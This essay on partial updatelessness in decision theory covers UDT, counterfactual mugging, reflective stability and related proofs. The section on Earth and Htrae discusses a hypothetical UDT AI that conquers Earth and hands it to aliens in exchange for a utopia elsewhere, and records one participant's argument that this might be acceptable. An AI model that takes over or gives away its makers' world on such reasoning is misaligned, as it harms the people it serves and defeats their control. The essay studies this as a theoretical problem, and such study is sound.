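# Partial Updatelessness: Can an Agent Coherently Update on Some Facts and Not on Others?

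## Updating, policies and stability under reflection

In most decision theories, an agent updates its beliefs on what it observes, then takes the action that best serves its goals given those beliefs. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent instead follows the policy for responding to observations that looked best before it made any. It does so even after learning that it is in a case where the policy leaves it worse off. Partial updatelessness is a compromise in which the agent treats some of what it learns as settled and chooses as if the rest were still open. This compromise may not be coherent. The agent might want to rewrite itself, might contradict itself, or might back out of a bargain that an earlier version of itself would gladly have made.

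### Prior, conditioning and policy

An agent decides every morning whether to carry an umbrella. Before looking outside, it expects that out of 100 mornings, 27 will have clouds and then rain, 18 clouds and no rain, 3 a clear sky and then rain, and 52 a clear sky and no rain. These figures give its prior, the probabilities it assigns before making an observation. If it sees clouds, it can discard the 55 clear mornings and consider only the 45 cloudy ones. Rain follows on 27 of those, so its probability of rain rises from 30 per cent to 60. This is called conditioning, or updating. Suppose carrying the umbrella causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked causes 5. Under clouds, the expected annoyance of going without the umbrella is 3, so the agent takes it. Under a clear sky, it is only about 0.27, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home. An agent that always chooses by the probabilities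 that remain after conditioning is updateful.

The agent could also decide in bed by choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. There are only four policies here. Always carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 1, never carrying it 1.5, carrying it only under clear skies 1.9, and carrying it only under clouds 0.6. These values are ex ante, meaning that the agent calculates them from its prior, before it looks. An updateless agent picks the policy with an expected loss of 0.6 and then, on seeing clouds, takes the umbrella because the policy prescribes it.

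So both agents do the same thing, and being updateless does not stop an agent from responding to evidence. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, an agent states the probability of red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. Dai's agent never explicitly conditions on anything, but its best policy is still to report the share of red among the remaining balls, which is one half at the start and four ninths if the first ball drawn is red. A Bayesian who updates after every draw reports the same numbers.

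### Counterfactual mugging

The umbrella is an easy case because what the agent does under clouds doesn't affect what happens on clear mornings. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which what the agent would do in one outcome affects what it receives in the other. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the $100.

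The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 under the prior, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. After the agent conditions on tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0.

Nesov set up the game to exclude ordinary reasons for paying. Omega will not come back, so paying cannot improve the agent's reputation with it. The coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that quantum mechanics might imply, so the agent cannot justify paying by pointing to copies of itself that win the prize elsewhere. An agent that heard of the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, which would give it a reason to pay, but this agent hears of the game only after the toss. People who find it absurd to pay for a prize that can no longer arrive accept the same two calculations as those who would pay. The two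 sides disagree about which calculation should guide the choice.

A branch is one possible outcome of an uncertain variable, together with the version of the agent that would exist in that outcome. The mugging has a heads branch and a tails branch, and what the agent would do in the tails branch changes how much it receives in the heads branch. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 essay on making UDT runnable on a computer, calls this kind of link a cross-branch effect. The umbrella problem has no cross-branch effects, so the updateful and updateless agents choose the same action in it.

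### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Write u for utility (a number for how good an outcome is), o for what the agent observes and a for an action. E[ … | … ] is the average utility by the agent's prior, taking as given whatever stands to the right of the bar. An updateful agent that observes o takes the action with the highest value of

E[u | o, a].

Dai's first version, now UDT 1.0, drops the observation from the things taken as given. With π for the agent's own policy, so that "π(o) = a" reads "I respond to o with a", the rule is

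π(o) = the a that maximises E[u | π(o) = a].

The agent still uses the observation to identify which response it is choosing, but no longer uses it to exclude possibilities from the evaluation. In the mugging, when the coin lands tails, the agent compares the average payoff over both branches if it pays ($4,950) with the average if it refuses ($0), so it pays.

In early 2010, Dai found that this version could fail to coordinate with itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a case with two buttons. Someone asks the agent to press red or green, wipes its memory of having chosen, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. The agent knows these terms in both rounds.

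Green twice is plainly best. But UDT 1.0 picks one response at a time, and at each step it has to guess what its other self does. Let q be the probability it gives to the other self's pressing green. If it treats that guess as independent of its own choice, green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red wins whenever q is below one third. An agent with a gloomy enough prior about itself presses red both times and walks away with $5. (The two rounds have to look different to the agent for this to happen. If they looked identical, a single response would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would press green.)

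UDT 1.1 fixes the fault by choosing the whole policy at once:

π = the f that maximises E[u | π = f],

where f runs over all complete policies. For the buttons there are four, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent takes the first. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the two versions side by side, and his notation brings out that the calculation in UDT 1.1 uses no observation at all. The agent can do it once and afterwards merely look up the answer.

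*UDT1.01* explains the same fault in terms of game theory, treating the agent's selves in different situations as players. If none of them updates, they all share the ex ante utility function, but they can still get stuck where no player gains by changing its choice alone, such as pressing red twice. Updating makes things worse because each self then cares only about its own branch, so the players no longer want the same thing. The self on tails who refuses Omega and the poorer self on heads are two such players.

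None of this depends on whether one accepts causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, or evidential decision theory, which judges it by what it is evidence for. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines updatelessness as the property of not conditioning on observed variables, and treats it as independent of the choice between those two theories. Its test case is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the million, to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. Ordinary causal and evidential agents see the million and take both boxes, while an updateless causal agent takes only the box with the million.

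### Reflective stability

An updateful agent that hears of Omega's game before the toss wants its later self to pay on tails, but knows that its later self will refuse. This is a failure of dynamic consistency, the condition that earlier and later selves agree on a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* traces this kind of failure, along with many other problems such as addiction, to the fact that agents make their choices at different times.

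An agent is reflectively stable if, given the chance to rewrite its own way of deciding, it does not prefer to. Demski and colleagues add that any such claim is relative to a list of possible rewrites, since an agent may prefer none of the rewrites on one list but prefer one that appears on a longer list. In *Reflective Stability*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is stable in some respect only if every successor it would build resembles it in that respect. His example is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility exceeds some threshold. It fails the stricter test because it would approve of a successor like itself but might equally approve of one that maximises expected utility. It passes the weaker test because it does not prefer the change. The weaker test seems right for partial updatelessness, where the worry is that the agent would prefer to change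 how it decides.

Dynamically inconsistent agents also tend to be unstable. Before the toss, the updateful agent would gladly become an agent that pays. Yudkowsky claims more broadly, in the abstract of *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), that causal and evidential agents, given the option, would choose to imitate an agent that uses timeless decision theory (a forerunner of UDT) on a large class of problems.

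But an agent can have either property without the other. If the updateful agent is offered the rewrite after the coin has landed tails, it has no reason to accept, at least as far as this game goes. Its earlier and later selves disagreed about the plan, but the later self is now in charge and is content to stay as it is. Conversely, suppose a patron gives a large prize to any agent that decides by some method other than UDT, whatever it then does. A UDT agent would rewrite itself at once, and its earlier and later selves would agree completely that it should. Demski and colleagues call a problem unfair if it punishes an agent for how it thinks rather than for what it does. Their tiling theorems, which are proofs that agents of a given kind do not prefer to change specified properties of their later selves, assume that such problems do not arise. Even without unfair problems, UDT 1.0 is unstable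 wherever it faces something like the two buttons, because there it has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

### Partial updatelessness

An agent that values paying at $4,950 in counterfactual mugging is already only partly updateless, because it takes Omega's presence and honesty as given. This leaves out other beings it might have met. One reply to *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces No-mega, an equally honest being that pays $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. If an agent must fix its policy before it knows which of the two it will meet, and gives No-mega probability p, then paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Refusing is therefore better once p exceeds about 33 per cent.

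Another reply raises a dilemma. If the agent uses the prior it had before it knew about Omega, it needs a reason to trust such an old prior. If it uses everything it now knows, it knows that the coin landed tails and that paying only loses money. The standard answer is a middle option, in which the agent conditions on Omega's presence but not on how the coin landed.

That manoeuvre has an exact general form. A partition divides the possible worlds into exclusive cells that together cover everything, such as "X is true" and "X is false". Fix a partition whose cells the agent will be able to tell apart by the time it acts. For each cell C, the agent chooses a policy for the observations it might make inside C:

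f for cell C = the f that maximises E[u | C, π = f within C].

It then finds out which cell is actual and follows that cell's policy. It conditions on the cell and on nothing finer.

The fully updateless and fully updateful agents are the two ends of this scale. If one cell contains every possible world, C adds no information and the formula is UDT 1.1. If each cell contains a single observation o, a policy is just a single action and the formula becomes E[u | o, a], the updateful agent's rule. Every partition between these two gives a partially updateless agent, and even a handful of observations allows many such partitions.

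For an example from the middle of the scale, suppose the umbrella agent sees both the sky and a coin flip before it acts, and Omega plays its usual game with the coin. The agent updates on the sky but not on the coin, so its cells are "clouds" and "clear". Under clouds it takes the umbrella, and it also pays the $100 on tails because heads and tails are still equally likely inside the cell. A fully updateless agent would do the same, while a fully updateful one would take the umbrella and keep its $100.

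Suppose Omega now uses the sky instead of the coin. It asks for $100 if the sky is cloudy, and if the sky is clear it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid under clouds. Under the prior, the policy of paying is worth 0.55 × $10,000 − 0.45 × $100 = $5,455. An agent that updates on the sky refuses to pay when it sees clouds, because in the "clouds" cell paying only loses $100. The agent and its partition are the same as before, but Omega's rule now makes the payoff in the "clear" cell depend on what the agent would do in the "clouds" cell.

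The main reason to build an agent that gives up $5,455 is that the alternative ties every later choice to the prior, which may be poor. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent that has not yet had time to think can start with nearly arbitrary beliefs, and then what it "would have committed to" beforehand is nearly arbitrary too. Choosing everything at the start also takes an infeasible amount of computation. According to *UDT1.01*, the number of policies grows doubly exponentially with time. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, there are more than 10^300 policies. An agent that could safely take some matters as settled would rely less on its prior and have fewer policies to compare.

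There are three main candidates for what to take as settled. The first is the set of facts that fix the agent's values. An agent that cares about suffering but does not know whether insects suffer will want different things for insects once it finds out, and it may seem odd for it to keep serving aims it now regards as resting on a mistake. The second is logical fact, such as the millionth digit of pi, which follows from what the agent already accepts but which it had not worked out. (Omega can use such a digit as a "logical coin" in place of a real one.) The third is which prior is right. This is the most tempting candidate, given how bad a starting prior can be, but also the strangest, because ex ante value is value by some prior, and the agent would be updating on which prior to use.

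## The argument from trade between possible future selves

The plainest statement of the case against partial updatelessness concerns facts that fix an agent's values. It comes from an exchange on the forum LessWrong that began when *chantiel's Shortform* described how aliens might gain control of an AI on Earth without contacting it.

### Earth and Htrae

The AI runs UDT, and its goal is to promote the welfare of the creatures in the world it comes from. Far away, aliens build a world and fill it with AIs that have the same goal. In the first version, the aliens will destroy that world unless its AIs follow a policy, S, under which any such AI on Earth conquers Earth and hands it over. Another participant objected that a UDT agent shouldn't give in to threats, because the aliens would have no reason to make a threat they expected to fail. So chantiel replaced the threat with an offer. In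 the new version, the alien-built world is a ball of ice that its AIs can't improve on their own, and the aliens will turn it into a utopia if the AIs follow S. The other participant replied, "That just sounds like trade."

The respondent later named the second planet Htrae. A utopia there is worth 1 to the AIs on Htrae, and the utopia that Earth's AI could build is worth 10 to the AI on Earth. Everything else is worth 0. There are about a million times as many AIs on Htrae as on Earth, and chantiel assumes that the AI's prior probability of being in each place is proportional to the number of AIs there. The two policies then have these ex ante values:

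S: 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 0 ≈ 1

build a utopia on Earth: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 10 = 0.00001

S wins by a factor of about 100,000. So an AI that knows it is on Earth gives Earth away for the sake of a planet it would have cared about if it had been there.

The example needs one more assumption. An AI that can tell a ball of ice from Earth might follow S on Htrae and build a utopia on Earth, which would be better than either policy above. The aliens have to rule this out by helping only those AIs that would hand over Earth if they were on it. Their offer then works like Omega's, which pays on heads only if the agent would have paid on tails. (If the two planets looked the same to the AI, it couldn't treat them differently, but then it couldn't update on which one it was on either.)

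To protect Earth, chantiel suggested taking "the world I come from" out of the AI's goal. A separate system that would not act on the world would first work out what the AI's makers want, and the AI would receive the answer as a fixed goal that refers to Earth by description. Another option is a prior that makes the AI certain it is on Earth. chantiel thought this would be hard to specify and might damage the AI's reasoning elsewhere, since nothing would justify such certainty before the AI had looked around.

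The respondent instead proposed partial updatelessness, in which the AI updates on what "Earth" refers to and on anything else that clarifies the meaning of its utility function, but stays updateless about the rest. Let X be the planet the AI is on and is supposed to care about. The partition has two cells, "X = Earth" and "X = Htrae". In the first cell, S is worth 0 and building a utopia is worth 10, so Earth's AI builds the utopia. The respondent compared this to how children take on values from their surroundings. An adult doesn't keep serving all the values another upbringing might have produced, even if they keep to a policy in other matters.

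chantiel found the idea interesting but doubted that the AI would update only on the right things. In a version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in one box and $10 in another if it expects the agent to take only one of them, and otherwise leaves both empty. The first box is transparent, and the agent sees $1,000 in it. It might now reason that "Earth" evidently means a place where both boxes have money in them, that it cares only about how it does on Earth, and that it should therefore take both. The predictor foresees this, so agents who reason in this way find empty boxes.

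### The argument in steps

In the same comment that set out the proposal, the respondent had already raised a different difficulty, which was whether the proposal is stable under reflection, and had given what the comment calls the usual argument that it isn't. Until the agent knows X, it can raise its own expected utility by planning to do things that are very good by the lights of the self who finds that X is Htrae and slightly bad by the lights of the self who finds that X is Earth. In numbered form, the argument goes roughly as follows:

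1. Before the agent learns X, it thinks that X could turn out in more than one way, and it ranks policies by their expected utility over all of these branches.
2. If it updates on X, then once it knows X it will do what is best in its own branch and give no weight to the others.
3. Some other policy makes one branch worse off than this and another better off, and the gain outweighs the loss once each is multiplied by its probability.
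4. Before the agent learns X, it can bind itself to that other policy, at a cost smaller than the net gain.
5. An agent prefers to bind itself to a policy when doing so raises its expected utility.

Before the agent learns X, it therefore prefers to become one that doesn't update on X, so it is not reflectively stable.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is false in problems like the umbrella, where no branch can do anything for another. Premise 4 requires a time when the agent exists and doesn't yet know X. The respondent imagines a young agent that may grow up to be either Earthian or Htraean. It can make the bargain right away, because both of its possible later selves will develop from it and it can decide for both at once. Two agents that had already grown up separately would first need to know that their decisions were connected. But an AI that knows which planet it is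 on from the moment it is switched on never has this early period, so the argument as stated gives it no reason to rewrite itself.

The respondent also claims that both Earthians and Htraeans would have wanted the AI to follow the policy with the higher total, as long as nobody knew whom it would benefit. This seems right for a young AI that doesn't know where it is. It is less clear for the people of Earth, who would have wanted the bargain only if they hadn't known which planet they lived on, and they have always known. chantiel conceded that following S might be rational for the AI but added that "it wouldn't end well for us". The respondent was prepared to accept that, because if the trade is good by the AI's values, and its makers wanted it to have those values, then losing Earth is what the makers wanted on balance.

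That is a lot to accept, and the respondent didn't consider the matter settled. The thread leaves open whether an agent can separate its probabilities from its utilities at all, and whether updating on X amounts to reneging on the Htraeans.

### Updating cannot raise ex ante value

We can prove part of the argument without knowing anything about the planets. Given any partition whose cells the agent can tell apart when it acts, the partly updateless agent chooses a policy for each cell. Every observation it might make belongs to exactly one cell, so together these policies assign one action to every possible observation. They therefore form a single complete policy, g.

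Call the policy that UDT 1.1 picks h. Since g is among the policies that UDT 1.1 compares,

E[u | π = g] ≤ E[u | π = h].

So an agent that updates on some of what it learns can do no better, ex ante, than one that updates on nothing. The two tie in the umbrella case, but in counterfactual mugging the first agent does worse by $4,950 if it updates on the coin. In the case of Earth and Htrae, the two sides of the inequality are 0.00001 and about 1.

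Soto makes a related point in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An updateless agent may well decide to let a later action depend on later information, as an updateful agent would, if this looks best by its prior. It will not do this where the dependence looks harmful, for instance because other agents could exploit it.

The proof is short because it assumes a lot. It uses the same prior and utility function on both sides of the inequality, so someone who thinks the prior is badly wrong can accept the result and still see no reason to follow h. It also assumes that payoffs depend only on the policy, which rules out unfair problems, and it ignores the resources needed to compare policies.

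The inequality is also about averages, so some branches can do much worse under h than under g. Earth, for example, gets 10 under g and nothing under h.

### Exchanges in which both sides gain

"Trade" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what happens under S. In an ordinary trade, each side gives something up and gets something it prefers. Earth's AI gives up a utopia and gets nothing back. All it ever had in return was a chance of being on Htrae, and it now knows it isn't there. This is a bit like being asked to pay for a lottery ticket when you know it lost. The self that pays in *Counterfactual Mugging* is in the same position.

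Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently came up with a game in which both selves gain, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a fair coin and tells the agent how it landed. Whichever way that is, Omega asks for $100. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed the other way. There are four policies:

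| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The name fits because each self faces the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. On heads, the agent can take the behaviour of its tails self as given. Refusing then gets $10,000 rather than $9,900 if the tails self would pay, and $0 rather than a $100 loss if it would refuse, so refusing looks $100 better either way. The same reasoning applies on tails, so an agent that updates on the coin and reasons this way gets $0 however the coin lands. The policy "pay only on tails" has the same payoffs as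 paying in the original mugging. The new game in effect combines two muggings, one in each direction, so each self gets the $10,000 only if the other would pay.

In this case, an agent that ignores the other branch ends up $9,900 poorer in the branch it is actually in. The usual defence of refusing Omega, that the coin has landed and the other branch isn't real, is therefore much harder to maintain.

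Leong later revised the game to make this more vivid. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega asks for only $1, again whichever way the coin lands. If Omega has predicted that the agent would have refused had the coin landed the other way, it does $1 million worth of damage to the agent. An agent who never pays therefore loses $1 million, while one who always pays loses $1. Leong was challenging the assumption, already criticised by Scott Garrabrant, that once an agent makes an observation, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which that observation went differently. Garrabrant says that every argument he knows of for maximising expected utility assumes or implies this.

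Some commenters weren't convinced. One noted that the revision had turned a bribe into extortion, which matters to anyone who thinks a rational agent should accept bribes but resist extortion. Leong answered by stipulating that nobody would ever hear of the agent's choice, that Omega couldn't be deterred and that the situation would never recur. Another commenter refused to pay because the punishment could only come about through a self who didn't exist. The reply was that Omega's prediction does exist, because Omega made it in the actual world about the decision process the agent has just described. An agent that announces it would refuse should therefore expect Omega to have predicted that. The commenter then conceded that he might have misunderstood the problem. The reply seems to me stronger than the objection, though it isn't enough to establish updatelessness.

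An agent can pay in this game even if it gives no weight to the other branch for its own sake. If it knows that it decides the same way on heads and on tails, then paying on heads is strong evidence that it would have paid on tails, and so that it is about to receive $10,000. An evidential decision theorist could pay for that reason alone and still refuse in the original mugging, where paying brings the actual self nothing. Unequal demands, say $100 on heads and $200 on tails, weaken this reasoning because the two decisions are less obviously the same, although an agent that always pays would still gain $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails.

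### Where the gains go

Demski drew the relevant distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, which predates the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In what he calls all-upside cases, an agent that decides from an earlier point of view does better in the situation it is actually in. In mixed-upside cases, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes are real.

His example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can out-think the predictor. The agent works out what the predictor has predicted, treats it as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow every step of the agent's reasoning, but it can tell that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the large prize out. An agent that ignored what it could work out about the prediction and took one box would get the prize. His example of a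 mixed-upside case is counterfactual mugging.

The distinction helps to explain why the two-sided game is more persuasive. Let q be the prior probability of heads. In the original mugging, paying is worth $10,000q − $100(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above about 1 per cent. The case for paying therefore depends on the prior. In the two-sided game, always paying is worth $9,900 and never paying is worth $0 for every value of q, so two people who disagree completely about the coin can still agree that the first policy beats the second. (The prior does matter for the mixed policies. If heads is more than about 99 per cent likely, "pay only on tails" has the highest ex ante value.)

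Following S is a rather extreme mixed-upside choice. It beats building a utopia on Earth only if the prior probability of Htrae is above 10/11. At even odds, S is worth 0.5 and the utopia on Earth is worth 5. The aliens get their way because they can build AIs with few resources and each one counts in chantiel's prior. In a two-sided version, by contrast, the AI on each planet could give up 1 unit of its own planet's welfare, and a predictor would then add 5 units to the other planet if it expected the AI there to do the same. An AI that always gives would leave its planet 4 units ahead wherever it is, so Earth's inhabitants would have no cause to complain.

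One respondent to Demski questioned whether the gains really go to different places. On this view, they go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. The difference is that the mugged self exists whatever it does, while in Agent Simulates Predictor a different choice can make the agent's present situation impossible. The same is true in chantiel's Newcomb problem, where an agent that would take both boxes never sees the $1,000. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment rules out some possible worlds in a way that is certainly an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble. Some gambles are bad, and a comment in the same discussion gives the example of paying $10 in the real world for the sake of $1 million in a world that was extremely unlikely from the start.

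Another reply defended choosing whole policies by appeal to Savage's theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences among "acts" meet certain conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. An act in the theorem is any function from the things an agent doesn't control to the things it cares about. A policy is such a function, so the theorem applies to policies. This supports premise 1 for an agent still choosing among policies, but it doesn't show that an agent that has already learned X should choose among them again.

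The most direct objection was that an agent can't limit itself to the all-upside cases. If it could choose today to become an agent that pays in a counterfactual mugging tomorrow, it should do so according to ordinary expected utility theory, even though only one of its possible selves will gain. This is the same trade argument, and it doesn't depend on both sides gaining. On this view, an agent that accepts only all-upside commitments would rewrite itself at the first opportunity, so there is little point in studying it.

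Demski didn't dispute the reasoning for an ordinary coin, but he doubted it for logical facts. There it is unclear how much an agent should pretend not to know, and he suspected that mixed-upside updatelessness fails. He thought that the right theory might have to be reflectively consistent without being fully updateless in mixed-upside cases, or that we might have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what people wanted from it.

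## When updating costs nothing and when it costs something

The trade argument doesn't apply when what the agent does in one branch doesn't matter in any other. The proof is short, and an updating agent can start to lose when one of the proof's assumptions fails.

### The separable case

Take a partition with cells C₁, …, Cₙ that the agent can tell apart when it acts. A complete policy f then consists of parts f₁, …, fₙ, where fᵢ assigns an action to each observation the agent might make inside Cᵢ. The agent can combine the parts in any way it likes. Now assume two things:

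- The choice of policy doesn't change the probability of any cell, P(Cᵢ).
- Utility inside a cell depends only on what the agent does in that cell, so that E[u | Cᵢ, π = f] = Vᵢ(fᵢ) for some function Vᵢ.

The proof then goes as follows.

1. The average over all worlds is the average over the cells, each weighted by its probability. So E[u | π = f] = P(C₁)V₁(f₁) + … + P(Cₙ)Vₙ(fₙ).
2. Let gᵢ be the part with the highest value of Vᵢ. An agent that updates on the partition picks gᵢ when it finds itself in Cᵢ.
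3. For any policy f, Vᵢ(fᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(gᵢ) in every cell.
4. Multiplying by the probabilities and adding up gives E[u | π = f] ≤ E[u | π = g].

So no policy, including the one UDT 1.1 picks, beats g ex ante. The umbrella problem is an example. The agent's lowest expected loss is 1 under clouds and about 0.27 under a clear sky. The weighted average is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.27, or about 0.6, which is the figure the agent reached by comparing all four policies.

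In counterfactual mugging, the assumption about utility fails because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the assumption about probabilities fails. Each cell's payoff depends only on what the agent does in that cell, but what the agent would do on seeing the million dollars affects whether it ever sees them.

Such an effect is necessary for updating to cost anything, but it isn't sufficient. If Omega offered a prize of only $50, paying would be worth 0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $100 = −$25, so an updateless agent would refuse too. Now suppose the agent's actions elsewhere only add to or subtract from the utility in each cell. Inside each cell, g does at least as well as any rival on the part the agent controls there, so a rival can do better only through the cross-branch effects. Updating therefore can't cost more than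 the size of those effects, weighted by the probabilities of the cells they reach. In the original mugging this limit is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, and the actual loss is $4,950.

Updating does no harm when effects stay inside a cell of the partition. That is why updating on the sky cost the agent nothing when Omega used a coin, but thousands of dollars when Omega used the sky. An agent that knew in advance every cross-branch effect it would meet could choose a partition that kept each one inside a cell. This is the best case for partial updatelessness, but it requires a lot of foresight.

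### What links one branch to another

The usual link is a predictor, but if Omega predicts the agent by running a copy of it, the agent has reason to be unsure which branch it is in. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop this idea for causal decision theory (CDT). In Newcomb's problem, a closed box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects the agent to leave behind a visible $1,000. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put the million there. If it is real, doing so costs $1,000. Taking only the closed box is therefore better by $499,500 on average, even for an agent that considers only what its action causes.

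Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, Omega simulates the agent being told "tails" when the coin lands heads. An agent that hears "tails" is then equally likely to be the real agent on tails or the simulated one on heads. If it cares about the real agent's money in both cases, the expected value of paying is $4,950, the same as the ex ante figure. This agent updates on everything it knows and still pays, because hearing "tails" doesn't establish that the coin landed tails.

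Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, suitable beliefs of this kind make the ex ante best policies acceptable to a causal agent. But in some problems where the behaviour of other parts of the world depends discontinuously on the agent's policy, no reasonable set of such beliefs always works. A predictor also needn't run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that will act exactly as it does, but that is a larger step than doubting whether one is a simulation.

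Copies of an agent can affect each other without a predictor. Suppose two copies wake up, one in a red room and one in a green room. Each can give up 1 unit so that the other gains 5, and each cares only about what happens in its own room. If they update on the colour of their rooms and take each other's choice as given, neither gives and both end up with nothing, as in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, although always giving would have left each 4 units ahead.

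The third source is values that reach across branches. These are sometimes called nosy values because the agent cares what happens in branches where it would hold different values. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be on Earth or on Htrae. On Earth it would care about quiet seas on every planet, and on Htrae it would care only about shipping. Filling Htrae's seas with ships is worth 1 to the Htraean self and −3 to the Earthian self. Keeping the ships out is better ex ante by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, but an agent that updates on being on Htrae will launch them.

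### Before and after the agent knows

An agent that acts early enough can secure many gains between branches without being updateless. Suppose that before the coin toss, someone offers it a bet that loses $100 on tails and wins $10,000 on heads. An updateful agent accepts, because it doesn't yet know how the coin will land and the bet's expected value is $4,950. The payoffs are the same as those of paying Omega. Similarly, a young AI that doesn't yet know X gives weight to both of its possible later selves when it decides what to build. At that stage, the updateful and updateless rules can differ only because of what the agent expects its later selves to do.

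Updateful and updateless agents differ in the actions they take after learning X. If the updateful agent could bind itself beforehand, it would lose only whatever utility it gave up to do so, which could be none. But Omega appears only after the coin toss, when it is too late for the agent to bind itself.

Some philosophers think that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines this principle, which he draws from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Their main example is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. The first is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others,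 so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she could take the first hundred and stop. Eve learns nothing along the way, so her trouble comes from choosing one act at a time, as with the red and green buttons.

Meacham rejects the principle because a problem in which Eve can bind herself has more options, which makes it a different problem. Her doing well there shows only that she would do well in another situation. He accepts that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding, but some theories do avoid these results, so the excuse fails. His argument also seems right about counterfactual mugging, where an agent can get the higher ex ante value without binding, just by having a different way of choosing.

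### Real branches and merely possible ones

In the Earth and Htrae case, both selves exist, but after a coin toss only one does. The ex ante calculation works the same way in both cases because it averages over whatever the prior allows, but updating has a different effect in each.

An AI that learns it is on Earth can still care about Htrae. If it valued both planets on the same scale wherever it was, handing over Earth would be worth 1 and building a utopia there would be worth 10, both before and after it learned its location, so it would lose nothing by updating. The aliens' huge number of AIs gave them leverage only because each AI cared about the planet it was on. Updating was harmful in combination with these self-centred values. Selves that both exist might also be able to bargain after they know X.

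In the coin case, caring equally about everyone gives an agent no reason to pay once it conditions on tails, because nobody gets the $10,000. To justify paying, it has to appeal to the value of the policy before the toss or to the chance that it is in a simulation. This helps explain why people find it easier to accept paying for other real people than for a self that never existed. If the coin were quantum and every outcome really happened in some world, the mugging would be more like the case of the two planets.

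### Two axioms behind Bayesian updating

Economists who study when an agent ought to update by conditioning rely on two principles, which Galanis (2019) sets out in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*. If two plans differ only in what they pay when an event A happens, dynamic consistency, in this literature, requires an agent that learns A to rank them as it did before. Consequentialism requires the agent to ignore what the plans would have paid in events that didn't happen.

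*Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato 2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from a set of axioms. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach 2021) restates the result: if an agent maximises expected utility given each thing it might learn, the two principles together are necessary and sufficient for Bayesian updating. To see why they are sufficient, suppose the agent has learned A and is comparing plans r and s.

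1. By consequentialism, payoffs outside A don't matter. So we can replace r with a plan t that pays what r pays inside A and what s pays outside it.
2. Since t and s differ only inside A, dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank them as it did before it learned A.
3. Before it learned A, it compared their expected utilities. Everything outside A cancels out, leaving the sum over the worlds w in A of P(w) × (utility of r in w − utility of s in w).
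4. Dividing by P(A) turns each P(w) into the conditional probability P(w | A) and doesn't change which plan comes out ahead.

So the agent ranks r and s by the probabilities that remain after conditioning. The separable proof relied on the same cancellation as step 3.

In counterfactual mugging, let r be paying, s refusing and A tails. Then t is the plan that loses $100 on tails and wins nothing on heads. Omega doesn't offer this plan, but an updater in effect compares it with refusing. The updater satisfies both axioms and still abandons the policy it would have chosen before the toss. The economists' dynamic consistency is therefore weaker than agreement between earlier and later selves about which available plan to follow. An agent can have dynamic consistency without that agreement when it can't change what happens in A without changing what happens elsewhere.

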